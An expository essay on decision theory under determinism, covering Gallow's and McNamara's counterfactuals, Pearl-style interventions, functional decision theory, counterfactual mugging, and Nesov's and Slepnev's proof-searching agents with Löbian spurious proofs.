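Gallow keeps the first three claims and gives up the fourth. He represents the bet on the laws with a causal model containing three variables: her choice, whether there is a miracle, and how much she wins. To find out what would have happened if she had taken bet B, he changes the choice and leaves the miracle variable alone, because her choice doesn't influence it. There is still no miracle, so bet B pays $1. A second model replaces the miracle variable with one for the initial conditions, which also stay the same when he changes her choice. CDT therefore recommends bet A in both cases.

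No correct model contains her choice, the miracle variable and the initial conditions together. Gallow requires that the variables in a model can take every combination of values, but the actual initial conditions and the absence of a miracle allow only one choice. So he can say separately that the laws would have held and that the initial conditions would have been the same, but his theory doesn't determine whether both would have been true together.

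In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz asks why the agent's choice doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, if all the nearest worlds where she chooses differently contain one. Gallow answers by also considering slightly different ways she could have made her *actual* choice. On Lewis's view, these need miracles too, so miracles aren't tied to just one of the bets. Schwarz objects that the actual world is surely more similar to itself than any world with a miracle is. Gallow acknowledges that he is stipulating a technical notion of closeness, but that notion then needs some other justification.

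The most serious objection to Gallow's proposal also comes from Schwarz, who thinks that two correct partial models should combine into a larger one. Gallow replies that current techniques can't handle overlapping variables, and that working out how to include them would be worthwhile. But Schwarz points out that success would create a problem for Gallow's theory. In a combined model, changing the agent's choice would have to change the initial conditions, cause a miracle or produce a contradiction, and the theory was meant to avoid all three.

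It also matters for betting. In Schwarz's example, someone offers the agent a bet that there is no miracle, then a bet that the initial conditions are *c*, and then a single deal that adds the two payoffs together. Gallow's theory recommends the first two bets but has no model for the third. Gallow answers that it can be reasonable to bet that a coin won't land heads, and to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will do neither. That is true, but Schwarz's third deal doesn't require both bets to win. If the two coin bets cost 50 cents each and pay $1, a deal that adds them together costs $1 and always pays $1, so it is reasonable to accept.

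McNamara keeps CDT's counterfactual formula and lets the context determine what to hold fixed. Whether Caesar would have used nuclear weapons or catapults if he had fought in Korea depends on what the speakers have in mind. In another of his examples, someone declines a bet that a coin already in the air will land heads, and it does. "If you had accepted, you would have won" seems true, although it holds fixed how the coin landed, which happened after the choice. According to McNamara, this is because the question at issue is how the coin landed, and accepting the bet wouldn't have affected the answer. In general, he holds fixed the answer to the question that the context raises, as long as the act doesn't influence that answer and every option is compatible with every possible answer.

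The bet on the laws raises the question of whether *L* is true. With the answer held fixed, betting on *L* is best because she is almost certain of it. The bet on the past raises two questions. One is whether *H* is true, which gives the earlier table and favours bet B. The other gives a table that describes the same situation equally well:

| | *L* is true | *L* is false, *H* is true | *L* is false, *H* is false |
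|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Win $1 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B | Lose $1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

She is almost certain she is in the first column, where bet A is better. She can't hold both answers fixed, because *H* and *L* together rule out bet B. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed. His version of the counterfactual formula gives the same values as EDT, about $1 for bet A and about −$1 for bet B. In Newcomb's problem, he thinks the only relevant question is how much money is in the closed box, so she should take both boxes.

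A one-boxer will say that Newcomb's problem also raises the question of whether the predictor is right. McNamara replies that the agent's choice affects the answer to that question but doesn't affect the laws. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a view about what the agent controls, which the context doesn't supply. McNamara also has to let the distant past vary with the agent's choice in one case while holding a recent prediction fixed in the other.

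*The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (Fernandes 2024) proposes going back to the latest time at which the act and its absence were both reasonably probable, ideally about 0.5 each. If the laws are deterministic, we hold the large-scale history up to that point fixed and let the microscopic details vary. We then suppose the act and use the probabilities physics gives for what follows. Suppose your friend Clare meets you at a café. If she hadn't turned up, some mishap would probably have delayed her, and you would have got a text explaining why. This requires no miracle and no bizarre behaviour from Clare, such as swerving past the café for no reason.

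Applied to Ahmed's two bets, this method seems to favour bet A, because the laws always hold and *H*, if it concerns microscopic details, can vary with the agent's choice. Newcomb's problem is harder for the method. Once the million is in the closed box, it is already very probable that the agent will take only that box, so we may have to rewind to before the prediction. The prediction would then vary with her choice, and one-boxing would look better. Fernandes designed the method for reasoning from evidence, and she argues in reply that we shouldn't expect the same relation always to show what we control. That limits the proposal's use in decision theory, since an agent who wants to know what she can bring about may need a different relation.

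### Changing the decision rule

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson respond by modifying CDT so that the agent holds the laws fixed when she compares her options. Adopting Dorr's counterfactuals while leaving the rest of CDT unchanged isn't enough. Kment credits Williamson and Sandgren with a counterexample to that combination, and his own second bet is another. Sandgren and Williamson also need a reason to hold the laws fixed rather than the past, since the agent controls neither.

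Kment makes the decision rule depend on what the agent believes about determinism. He thinks she should assume that an act is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect, and evaluate it by what happens in worlds where she performs it and those facts still hold. If those facts determine what she does, only one act is compatible with them, so she learns something about those facts by supposing an act, and she should use EDT. If they leave her act open, she should use CDT. When she isn't sure whether they determine her act, she should average the two assessments, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each possibility is.

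In Kment's bet on the past, the agent is certain that the past and the laws determine her act, so she uses EDT and keeps her arm down. She doesn't count the $10 she would win in a world she is sure isn't actual. According to McNamara, Kment thinks that considering such worlds in deliberation is a form of wishful thinking.

Kment has to give up the dominance principle behind two-boxing and replace it with a restricted one. An agent who is certain that her act is determined should take one box in Newcomb's problem, even though nothing she does affects the contents. Even a little weight on EDT can decide the choice. With a 90% reliable predictor, one-boxing is $799,000 better under EDT and $1,000 worse under CDT. If the weights are the same for both acts, with 1% on EDT and 99% on CDT, one-boxing is better by 0.01 × $799,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $7,000. Someone who takes both boxes because the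 money is already there will find it odd that a slight suspicion of determinism should change her mind.

### What physics leaves open

The people in this dispute can agree on every physical fact, including that the laws are deterministic, that the past and the laws entail the act, and that nothing the agent does now will change the past or the laws. These facts rule out a world with the same past, the same laws and a different act. But they don't determine which of the three to change when the agent asks what would have happened, so they don't select a single outcome rule.

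The choice depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. Someone working out why Clare is late has good reason to let earlier events vary. Someone deciding whether to take a bet wants to know what she will gain by taking it, so she has good reason to reject any rule that leads her to accept a certain loss for a payoff she is sure she won't receive.

But a two-boxer also thinks that deliberation is about what she can affect, so she wants to hold the past fixed. Elga's proof shows that she can't satisfy both demands if she starts from the same probabilities in each problem. To choose between them, she needs a more specific view of what deliberation is for, which one-boxers and two-boxers already disagree about.

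## Varying the act, the agent's makeup or the algorithm's output

Lewis and Dorr disagree about what else would have been different, but both begin by supposing that the agent's body does something else. The agent could instead suppose that she had a different kind of brain, or that her reasoning had a different result everywhere it takes place. Each supposition gives her a different set of alternatives, and in Newcomb's problem they don't all favour the same choice.

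### Setting a variable in a causal graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to work out such suppositions with causal graphs. Each node in a graph stands for a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. In an example from Salamon (2009), *Why Pearl helps reduce “could” and “would”*, the season influences whether the day is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week influence how many people go to the beach.

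Suppose last Wednesday was cloudy, and we want to know whether more people would have gone if it had been sunny. We keep the day as Wednesday and intervene on the weather, as Fred did on smoking in his diagram. To do this, we set the weather to "sunny" and remove the arrow to it from the season. Pearl writes this intervention as do(weather = sunny). We then use the remaining arrows to work out how many people would have gone.

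Intervening on a variable is different from learning its value. Suppose summer and winter are equally likely, and 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days are sunny. Someone who learns that Wednesday was sunny should become 80% confident that it was in summer. If we instead intervene to make Wednesday sunny, the probability of summer stays at 50%, because the intervention removes the causal arrow from season to sunshine that made sunshine evidence of the season.

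Yudkowsky and Soares use this notation to compare CDT with FDT. Under CDT, the agent ranks each act *a* by the expected value given do(act = *a*), whereas under FDT she ranks it by the expected value given do(output of her decision function = *a*). The only other difference between the formulas is how they treat what she has observed.

### Three nodes for one choice

Salamon points out that we have to decide which variable represents the agent's choice. Once we know which variable to set, the rest is mechanical. She considers three candidates, which are the agent's physical act, the agent's "innards" (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions) and the output of the abstract computation the agent carries out. Yudkowsky proposed the third in a theory that led to FDT.

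Salamon draws a separate graph for each, but a commenter on her post suggests how to combine them. In Newcomb's problem, the combined graph starts with the output of the computation, and an arrow runs from there to the agent's makeup. One arrow from her makeup leads to her act. Another leads to the prediction, because the predictor has scanned her brain, and the prediction determines the contents of the closed box. Her act and the contents of the box determine her payoff.

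If she intervenes on her act, she removes the arrow from her makeup to the act. The prediction isn't downstream of her act, so it stays the same whatever she does, and she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Salamon thinks an agent who reasons like this is a causal decision theorist.

If she intervenes on her makeup, the prediction changes with it. With a 90% reliable predictor, taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, as under EDT, so she takes one box. Intervening on the output of the computation gives the same two values, because both her act and the prediction depend on that output.

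To tell these two interventions apart, we need a case in which another agent runs the same computation as the agent making the decision but isn't affected by her makeup. Salamon uses a prisoner's dilemma against an agent called Clippy, who can't scan her brain. A variant suggested in the comments distinguishes both interventions from correlation alone. In this variant, the predictor looks only at a coloured dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot has always marked a malfunction that makes people answer "one box" to every question. A blue dot has always marked a working brain, and everyone with a working brain has taken both boxes. The predictor fills the closed box for people with red dots.

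| What the agent varies | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma against a copy her innards don't influence | Predictor that reads only the dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her physical act | Both boxes | Defect | Both boxes |
| Her innards | One box | Defect | Both boxes |
| The output of the computation | One box | Cooperate | Both boxes |

In the dilemma, an agent who varies her act holds the copy's choice fixed and gets $1,000 more by defecting. An agent who varies her makeup also holds the copy's choice fixed and defects, because no arrow runs from her makeup to the copy's. She would cooperate only if having a cooperative makeup physically caused the copy to cooperate. An agent who varies the output of the computation changes both choices, because each player's makeup is downstream of it. She compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection and cooperates.

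In the dot case, the prediction again stays the same if the agent varies her act. It also stays the same if she varies the output of the computation, because the predictor runs no version of her reasoning, and reasoning her way to taking one box wouldn't have given her the malfunction or turned her dot red.

When the agent's innards are varied, the verdict depends on what causes the dot. As a reply under Salamon's post explains, an agent who intervenes on her innards treats them as uncorrelated with everything they don't physically affect. If a gene causes both the dot and the malfunction, changing her innards doesn't change the dot, and she should take both boxes. But if the malfunction turned the dot red, a malfunctioning brain would get her the million, so she would prefer to have one. The predictor's record is perfect in either case, so the record alone doesn't show whether the prediction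 depends on her innards.

### Spohn's case for taking one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box. His reason is closely related to intervening on innards, which may seem to depart from CDT because the agent no longer evaluates her acts. He had favoured two-boxing since 1976, but he came to think that the usual graph leaves out the decision. By a decision he means the agent's whole state of mind, including her beliefs, her desires and the intention she forms from them. Her act is the movement that follows.

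Once the decision has its own node, we need to know how it is related to the prediction. On the view Spohn attributes to Eells, some unknown earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction, and the tickle defence then leads to two-boxing. Spohn suggests that the decision causes both the act and the prediction, so deciding to take one box makes the million likely in the ordinary causal sense. If we leave the decision out of this graph, an arrow seems to run from the act back to the earlier prediction. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" because it only reflects their omitted common cause.

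He finds the point easier to see in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. If you leave the decision until noon, the scan will be over and you will have no reason to drink. If you decide tonight to drink, and your decision includes refusing to reconsider, that decision causes you both to get the money and to drink. Since $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, you should decide to drink and then do it.

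Spohn still counts this as CDT because every arrow in the full graph is causal. He would tell someone to smoke if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

The obvious difficulty is that the predictor acts before the agent has heard of the boxes. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, and may discover this when she deliberates. Similarly, people believe there are no polar bears in Africa long before anyone asks them. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

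It is a serious weakness. Someone's habits of reasoning may well have settled what she would choose, and a predictor could detect those habits. But if she is still undecided when she reaches the boxes, her decision comes after the prediction and can't have caused it, so by Spohn's reasoning she should take both boxes. His argument also gives her no reason to cooperate with a copy of herself in another room, since her decision doesn't cause the copy's.

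### Choosing a policy

Some predictors forecast how an agent would respond to something she may never observe. In a case known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it has forecast that she would have paid on tails. Suppose the forecasts are always right, the coin has landed tails, and the agent will never play again.

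Paying now costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing. Her act has no effect on the coin, and she already knows how it landed, so refusing is the rational choice under both CDT and EDT. She could instead compare policies, which are functions from what she might observe to what she does.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
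| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

To arrive at $4,950, she has to vary her policy and also use the probabilities from before the toss, which give half the weight to an outcome she knows didn't happen. If she compares the two policies using everything she now knows, the probability of heads is zero and the policy of paying is worth −$100.

FDT leads to the same result through its treatment of observations. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent who follows CDT updates her probabilities when she observes something, while an agent who follows FDT changes which node she intervenes on. After seeing tails, she asks what would follow if her decision function returned "pay" on the input tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor forecasts that same output, so the $10,000 counts in favour of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of FDT ranks whole policies, although this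 makes a difference only in certain multi-agent problems.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tried both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities avocado looks better, yet you should clearly choose hummus. In the comments, Abram Demski replies that the policy with the highest expected value, even by your earlier probabilities, is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. Under that policy, you now choose hummus.

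Demski is right about the sandwiches, because what you eat after discovering you like hummus has no effect on what would have happened if you had discovered you like avocado. You can therefore work out the best response to each discovery separately and get the same answer as by updating. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent does on tails affects what she would have received on heads, so the two methods give different answers.

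The objection remains that the agent knows the coin landed tails. Kment criticised CDT for counting money that an agent would win only in a world she is sure isn't actual, and the $10,000 is such money. An agent who pays has to care how her policy does across both possible outcomes of the coin toss. It is a further question whether the higher average is a good enough reason to care about this.

### Subjunctive dependence

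Intervening on an abstract computation requires a way to tell what depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They define the behaviour of two physical systems as subjunctively dependent on a function when both systems compute it.

The main example is a pair of calculators both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, unless something such as a cosmic ray interferes. The calculators need not share any history. One could be on Earth and the other on the far side of the universe, where aliens discovered arithmetic independently.

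Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. But if this calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink.

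Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion in the same way, because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. An agent who follows FDT treats the prediction as varying with her output and the lesion as fixed, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion case.

A near copy is harder to classify. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), the agent cooperates with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. But if the twin's algorithm gives a different answer in even one situation, it computes a different function, so it doesn't strictly satisfy the definition.

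If we tried to fix this by comparing the algorithms only in the situation at hand, we would count some choices as dependent on the agent's algorithm when they aren't. Suppose her algorithm returns "cooperate" in this dilemma, and she is playing against a machine that can only cooperate. The two give the same answer here, but the machine would still have cooperated if she had defected, so its choice doesn't depend on her algorithm's output.

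Whether the agent lets a near copy's choice vary with hers can change which act is better. Suppose she thinks that the copy will make the same choice as she does with probability *q*. With the payoffs from Lewis's version of the dilemma, if she lets the copy's choice vary with hers, cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for one-boxing under EDT. If she holds the copy's choice fixed, defecting is $1,000 better even when *q* is 0.99. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, but leave it to future work.

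### How far the change reaches

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks FDT changes too much when it compares acts. An agent who follows FDT considers a different act by supposing that the theory itself recommends it, so she must also suppose that every follower of FDT in the same situation does the same, including people who died long ago.

He gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable. If he compared his options by varying only his act or his makeup, he would stay childless, because neither affects what his father did.

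The verdict requires him to treat his own existence as uncertain, although he knows he exists. This is like giving weight to heads after seeing tails, so anyone who rejects the reasoning in counterfactual mugging can reject it here too. The example still shows that changing an abstract output can have wide effects.

Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose something more modest, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*". This could be true of someone, but mathematics fixes a function's output, so supposing that FDT's output is different means supposing something impossible. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* focuses on FDT's need for a theory of such suppositions.

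Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that a predictor forecasts the function she actually uses. To keep the forecast accurate, she would have to imagine her actual function behaving differently, which the proposal was supposed to avoid. The objection is weaker if she imagines having been a different kind of agent from the start, because a predictor that examined her would then have found something different. But an independently made copy of her would be the same as before, so imagining this works like imagining a change to her makeup and gives her no reason to cooperate.

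### Which function is a machine computing?

MacAskill has a more basic objection. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it does here, the foreign calculator computes a different function, one that adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. If people in that country use a minus sign for positive numbers, it computes the same function in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which function it computes, only two physical processes and our interpretations of them.

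A predictor's simulation of an agent is also a physical process. If physics doesn't determine which function the simulation computes, it doesn't determine whether the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's function. MacAskill concludes that, under FDT, the agent should take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

A defender of FDT can answer the example itself. If 6288 + 1048 had a different value, both displays would be different, whether we describe the foreign calculator as adding or as adding and then reversing the sign. Similarly, the agent needs to know which results of the simulation lead the predictor to fill the box, not what the predictor's symbols mean. This reply seems right, and it suggests that the definition should cover any process that uses the result of the computation, even if the process then transforms it.

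The general problem remains because, on most accounts, a process runs an algorithm if we can match its physical states to the algorithm's steps. If we are free enough in how we match them, a huge number of processes run a huge number of algorithms. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy happens to match FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposes a different output would then also have to suppose a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

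Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this. He thinks we need facts about which computations are taking place for other reasons too, such as knowing whether an organism is suffering. This argument will persuade only people who already think suffering is a matter of computation. He also suggests that claims about what would follow from a different output could be partly subjective, as probabilities are for Bayesians. This would let an agent use FDT without an agreed account of computation. But two agents could then agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about whether a prediction depends on their choice, without either being mistaken.

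Demski also points out that CDT takes a causal graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their position is worse in this respect. Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Demski suspects that the gap is smaller than it looks. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that the two are running on separate computers. This is a plausible guess about what the robot would come to believe, but an engineer could change a single bit in one computer and see that the other carries on as before. Nobody can run the corresponding experiment on the function, because nobody can change the sum of 6288 and 1048.

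### Predictors that don't run a copy

Even if we could always tell which function a process computes, many predictors wouldn't compute the same function as the agent. MacAskill suggests that the Scots might tend to take one box and the English might tend to take both. A predictor who knew only the agent's nationality could then do better than chance. On the most natural reading of FDT, this would be a mere correlation, and the agent should take both boxes. MacAskill finds this odd, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

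Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some of these cases. He adds that a national tendency might have a cause that is relevant to the agent's reasoning. For example, she might take both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she supposes that her reasoning had led her to take one box, she might also have to suppose that those 10% would choose differently, though they may be too few to change the prediction.

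MacAskill also objects that FDT relies on a sharp distinction where there isn't one. Suppose a lesion makes people take one box and also, by some physical route, causes money to appear in the closed box. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes. If instead someone looks at the lesion, works out what the agent will do and puts the money in, the agent should presumably take one. We can imagine many cases in between, where the onlooker understands less and less of what the lesion means, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice.

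Demski replies that any theory based on expected value has such points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small change can reverse their order. This answers the objection if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether an outcome depends on her decision, because the values then change gradually and only the choice jumps. But on the original definition, a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't, so if she is sure which, the values themselves can jump.

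Some defenders of FDT propose instead that a prediction depends on an agent if the correlation between them would survive a change in her source code. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor relies on eye colour. A designer could give a brown-eyed agent code that makes her take both boxes, and the predictor would be wrong about her. The correlation doesn't survive, so the prediction doesn't depend on her. Now suppose that the predictor studies her past choices. If she had run different code all along, she would have left a different record and the predictor would have predicted differently. The prediction therefore depends on her, although nobody has simulated her.

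Others reply that the original definition already covers this case, because her earlier choices were also outputs of her decision function. They consider a predictor that fills the closed box if the agent took one box in more than half of her last 100 games. An agent who knew this could take one box slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise. The closed box would always be full, and over many games she would average close to $1,000,500 per game. Taking one box every time would give her only $1,000,000 per game. Her best policy therefore depends on the predictor's use of her record, which a definition based on shared functions doesn't show by itself.

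People still disagree about whether FDT is precise enough to use. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the charge that it is too underspecified to give real recommendations. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) accepts that FDT's definitions may have problems, but argues that we can build well-defined variants that do what FDT was meant to do.

The source-code test is more precise than the original definition. Rewriting code is a physical change, so a designer can find out what happens to a prediction without first deciding which function the predictor computes. The test is harder to apply to people because people don't choose their source code.

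This test also excludes the case that made subjunctive dependence distinctive. If an engineer reprograms the calculator on Earth, the aliens' calculator will still display 7336, so by this test neither calculator's output depends on the other's code. The same holds for two players whom different people happened to build alike, so an agent who used the test would defect against her double. If a single designer had installed the same code in both players, changing that code would change both choices, and she would cooperate. She would treat the two doubles differently because of how they were made, even if they were physically identical.

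## Inferring dependence from a program with no inputs

Someone who knew how the predictor worked drew the path from the agent's reasoning to the prediction in the combined graph for Newcomb's problem, and so had already done the hardest part of the agent's work. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) proposed that the agent should instead use the definitions of the agent and the world to work out what depends on its decision.

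Most control problems include something to adjust. A room's temperature, for example, is a function of the thermostat's setting, and solving the problem means finding the best setting. Nesov's agent is given a constant world program, which takes no inputs, so the program's code alone determines its output. The agent's goal is to make this output as high as possible, but the program has no setting to adjust. The program's call to the agent isn't a setting either, though it may look like one, because the agent is also a constant program and we can replace the call with the agent's code.

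### Three programs for Newcomb's problem

The three programs below, slightly simplified from Nesov's, all describe Newcomb's problem. The number 1 stands for taking only the closed box and 2 for taking both.

```
world():
    closed = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    return closed if agent() == 1 else closed + 1000

world2():
    closed = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    return closed if agent() == 1 else closed + 1000

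world3(action):
    closed = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    return closed if action == 1 else closed + 1000
```

The first program calls the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. In world2, the predictor runs agent2(), which has the same output as agent() but may be written completely differently. The third program also uses agent2() for the prediction but takes the agent's act as an input.

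The input to world3 will be whatever agent() returns, and agent2() returns the same number, so the agent can only receive $1,000,000, by returning 1, or $1,000, by returning 2. Someone who is given world3 will naturally vary the input and hold everything else fixed, which makes taking both boxes look $1,000 better whatever agent2() returns. If agent2() returns 1, world3(1) is $1,000,000 and world3(2) is $1,001,000. If agent2() returns 2, world3(1) is $0 and world3(2) is $1,000.

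Nesov calls this mistake explicit dependence bias. The way the problem is written makes the dependence on the input explicit but hides another that matters just as much. His remedy is to define a new program that returns world3(agent()), forget where the two pieces were joined, and work out every dependence from scratch. With the code of world3 copied in, the new program is equivalent to world2.

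A two-boxer won't agree that this is a bias. She can say that the input to world3 represents exactly what her act causes, and that world2 omits the fact that the predictor finished before she began. According to *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a CDT agent given such a program would evaluate as much of it as it can, treat any part that takes too long as an unknown quantity with its own probabilities, and pick the act with the highest expected value. The agent can never finish simulating a copy of itself, because the copy would be simulating the agent in turn. So if agent2() is a copy, its output remains an unknown that doesn't vary with the act, and the agent takes both boxes.

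In the discussion below the post, its author adds that the same agent would take one box in the first program, where both calls go to a single function. Its choice therefore depends on whether the programmer used one name or two, which seems a poor reason to give up a million dollars. The author answers that two separate players should have two names even if their code is identical. This may be right, but then someone has to decide what counts as separate before writing the program, and the agent takes that decision as given.

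### An agent that searches for proofs

If the world program's output is already determined, it isn't obvious what the agent can control. Nesov points out that the agent has the code but hasn't worked out what it returns. The agent usually can't deduce whether a statement about its own decision, such as "agent() = 1", is true, but it can make the statement true and can deduce what the statement implies about the world's output.

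Vladimir Slepnev turned this idea into an algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent has the code of both programs and does the following:

1. It searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*".
2. Among the statements it has proved, it finds the one with the largest *u*.
3. It returns the *a* in that statement.

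The proofs for Newcomb's problem are short. If agent() = 1, the first world program puts the million in the closed box and returns $1,000,000. If agent() = 2, it leaves the box empty and returns $1,000. The agent doesn't need to examine its own code to prove this. For world2, it also needs a proof that agent2() and agent() have the same output. Either way, it proves the following statement:

*If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.*

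It then returns 1 and gets the million. Nobody had to tell it that the prediction varied with its decision.

In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is vacuously true whenever P is false. The agent returns 1, so the second half of this statement is vacuously true, but so is "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000". The first half is not vacuous, because the agent does return 1. Someone who has seen the agent's output can tell which half is vacuous, but the agent normally can't, because it would have to know its decision before making it.

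This ignorance also keeps the agent's reasoning about the other act coherent. Suppose the agent could prove both that returning 2 leads to $1,000 and that it leads to $2,000. It could then prove that it doesn't return 2, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it could also prove that returning 2 leads to $10 million. If the length limit left room for this proof, the agent would find it and return 2, contradicting the proof that it doesn't, so its theory would be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, the agent finds only one value for each act. The agent can't prove this itself, because it can't prove that its theory is consistent.

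Nesov concludes that a decision problem doesn't need to specify what the alternative worlds are like or how much they are worth. The agent cares only about the actual world, and the alternatives are by-products of its proofs. This avoids the choice between a miracle and a different past, since the agent derives everything from the code as it is.

But the alternatives have only a limited meaning. A commenter on Slepnev's post points out that the argument shows the best conditional will come true. It doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had returned something else, except in the sense the algorithm uses.

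The commenter illustrates the danger with a world that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose the agent relies on estimated probabilities instead of proofs, and gives 99% to both "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5". It therefore returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are now true, but the first is true only because the agent didn't return 1. A test that penalised only false beliefs would not penalise the agent, even though it needs conditionals that are true for the right reason.

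### Taking $5 when $10 is available

Requiring proofs doesn't guarantee this either. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take $5 or $10, in a universe that outputs whatever amount the agent takes. The agent knows the code of both. It looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to *x* and taking $10 leads to *y*, where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes $5, and otherwise it takes $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, but consider this statement, called P:

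*If the agent takes $5, the universe outputs 5, and if the agent takes $10, the universe outputs 0.*

If the agent takes $5, P is true, because its second half is about taking $10 and is therefore vacuously true. So if the agent could prove that it takes $5, it could also prove that taking $10 yields nothing. This would give it a reason to take $5.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb explains how the agent could get into this circle. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states it for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Whenever these axioms prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about a particular statement, they also prove the statement itself. So they prove that conditional only for statements they already prove, even though we trust them to prove only truths. Applied to a contradiction, the theorem implies that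 axioms which prove their own consistency are inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Applied to P, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof that $5 leads to 5 and $10 leads to 0, so it takes $5.
2. If it takes $5, both halves of P are true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms can prove this, because steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the agent and the universe.
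4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Each of these steps is logically valid, and P is true. *Embedded Agency* calls the result a spurious proof. The agent takes $5 because it can prove that taking $10 would be worth little, and it can prove this because it takes $5.

Slepnev's original agent is better protected because it compares all the proofs it finds within its limit. If it also proved that taking $10 leads to 10, it would have two values for the same act. With a high enough limit, it could then prove an even larger value for that act and take the $10. But the limit is arbitrary, and nothing in the world program shows how high it has to be.

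*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that a spurious proof can also lead an agent to choose the worse act when a separate program supplies the proofs. UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which ranks policies by what follows logically if the agent's algorithm selects them. In Slepnev's example, act 1 is worth 5 and act 2 is worth 10. The agent checks any proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid. The supplier searches only for a proof that act 1 leads to 5 and that any other act leads to at most 5. By the same reasoning as before, such a proof exists, and the agent chooses act 1.

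The supplier gives the agent only valid proofs, but ignores those that favour act 2. Slepnev adds that this could happen by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before paying out the 10. The genuine proof must include that calculation, while the spurious one can skip it. If the search starts with the acts that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent could make the right choice on the basis of a spurious proof. Even a record of right choices therefore wouldn't show that the agent was reasoning well.

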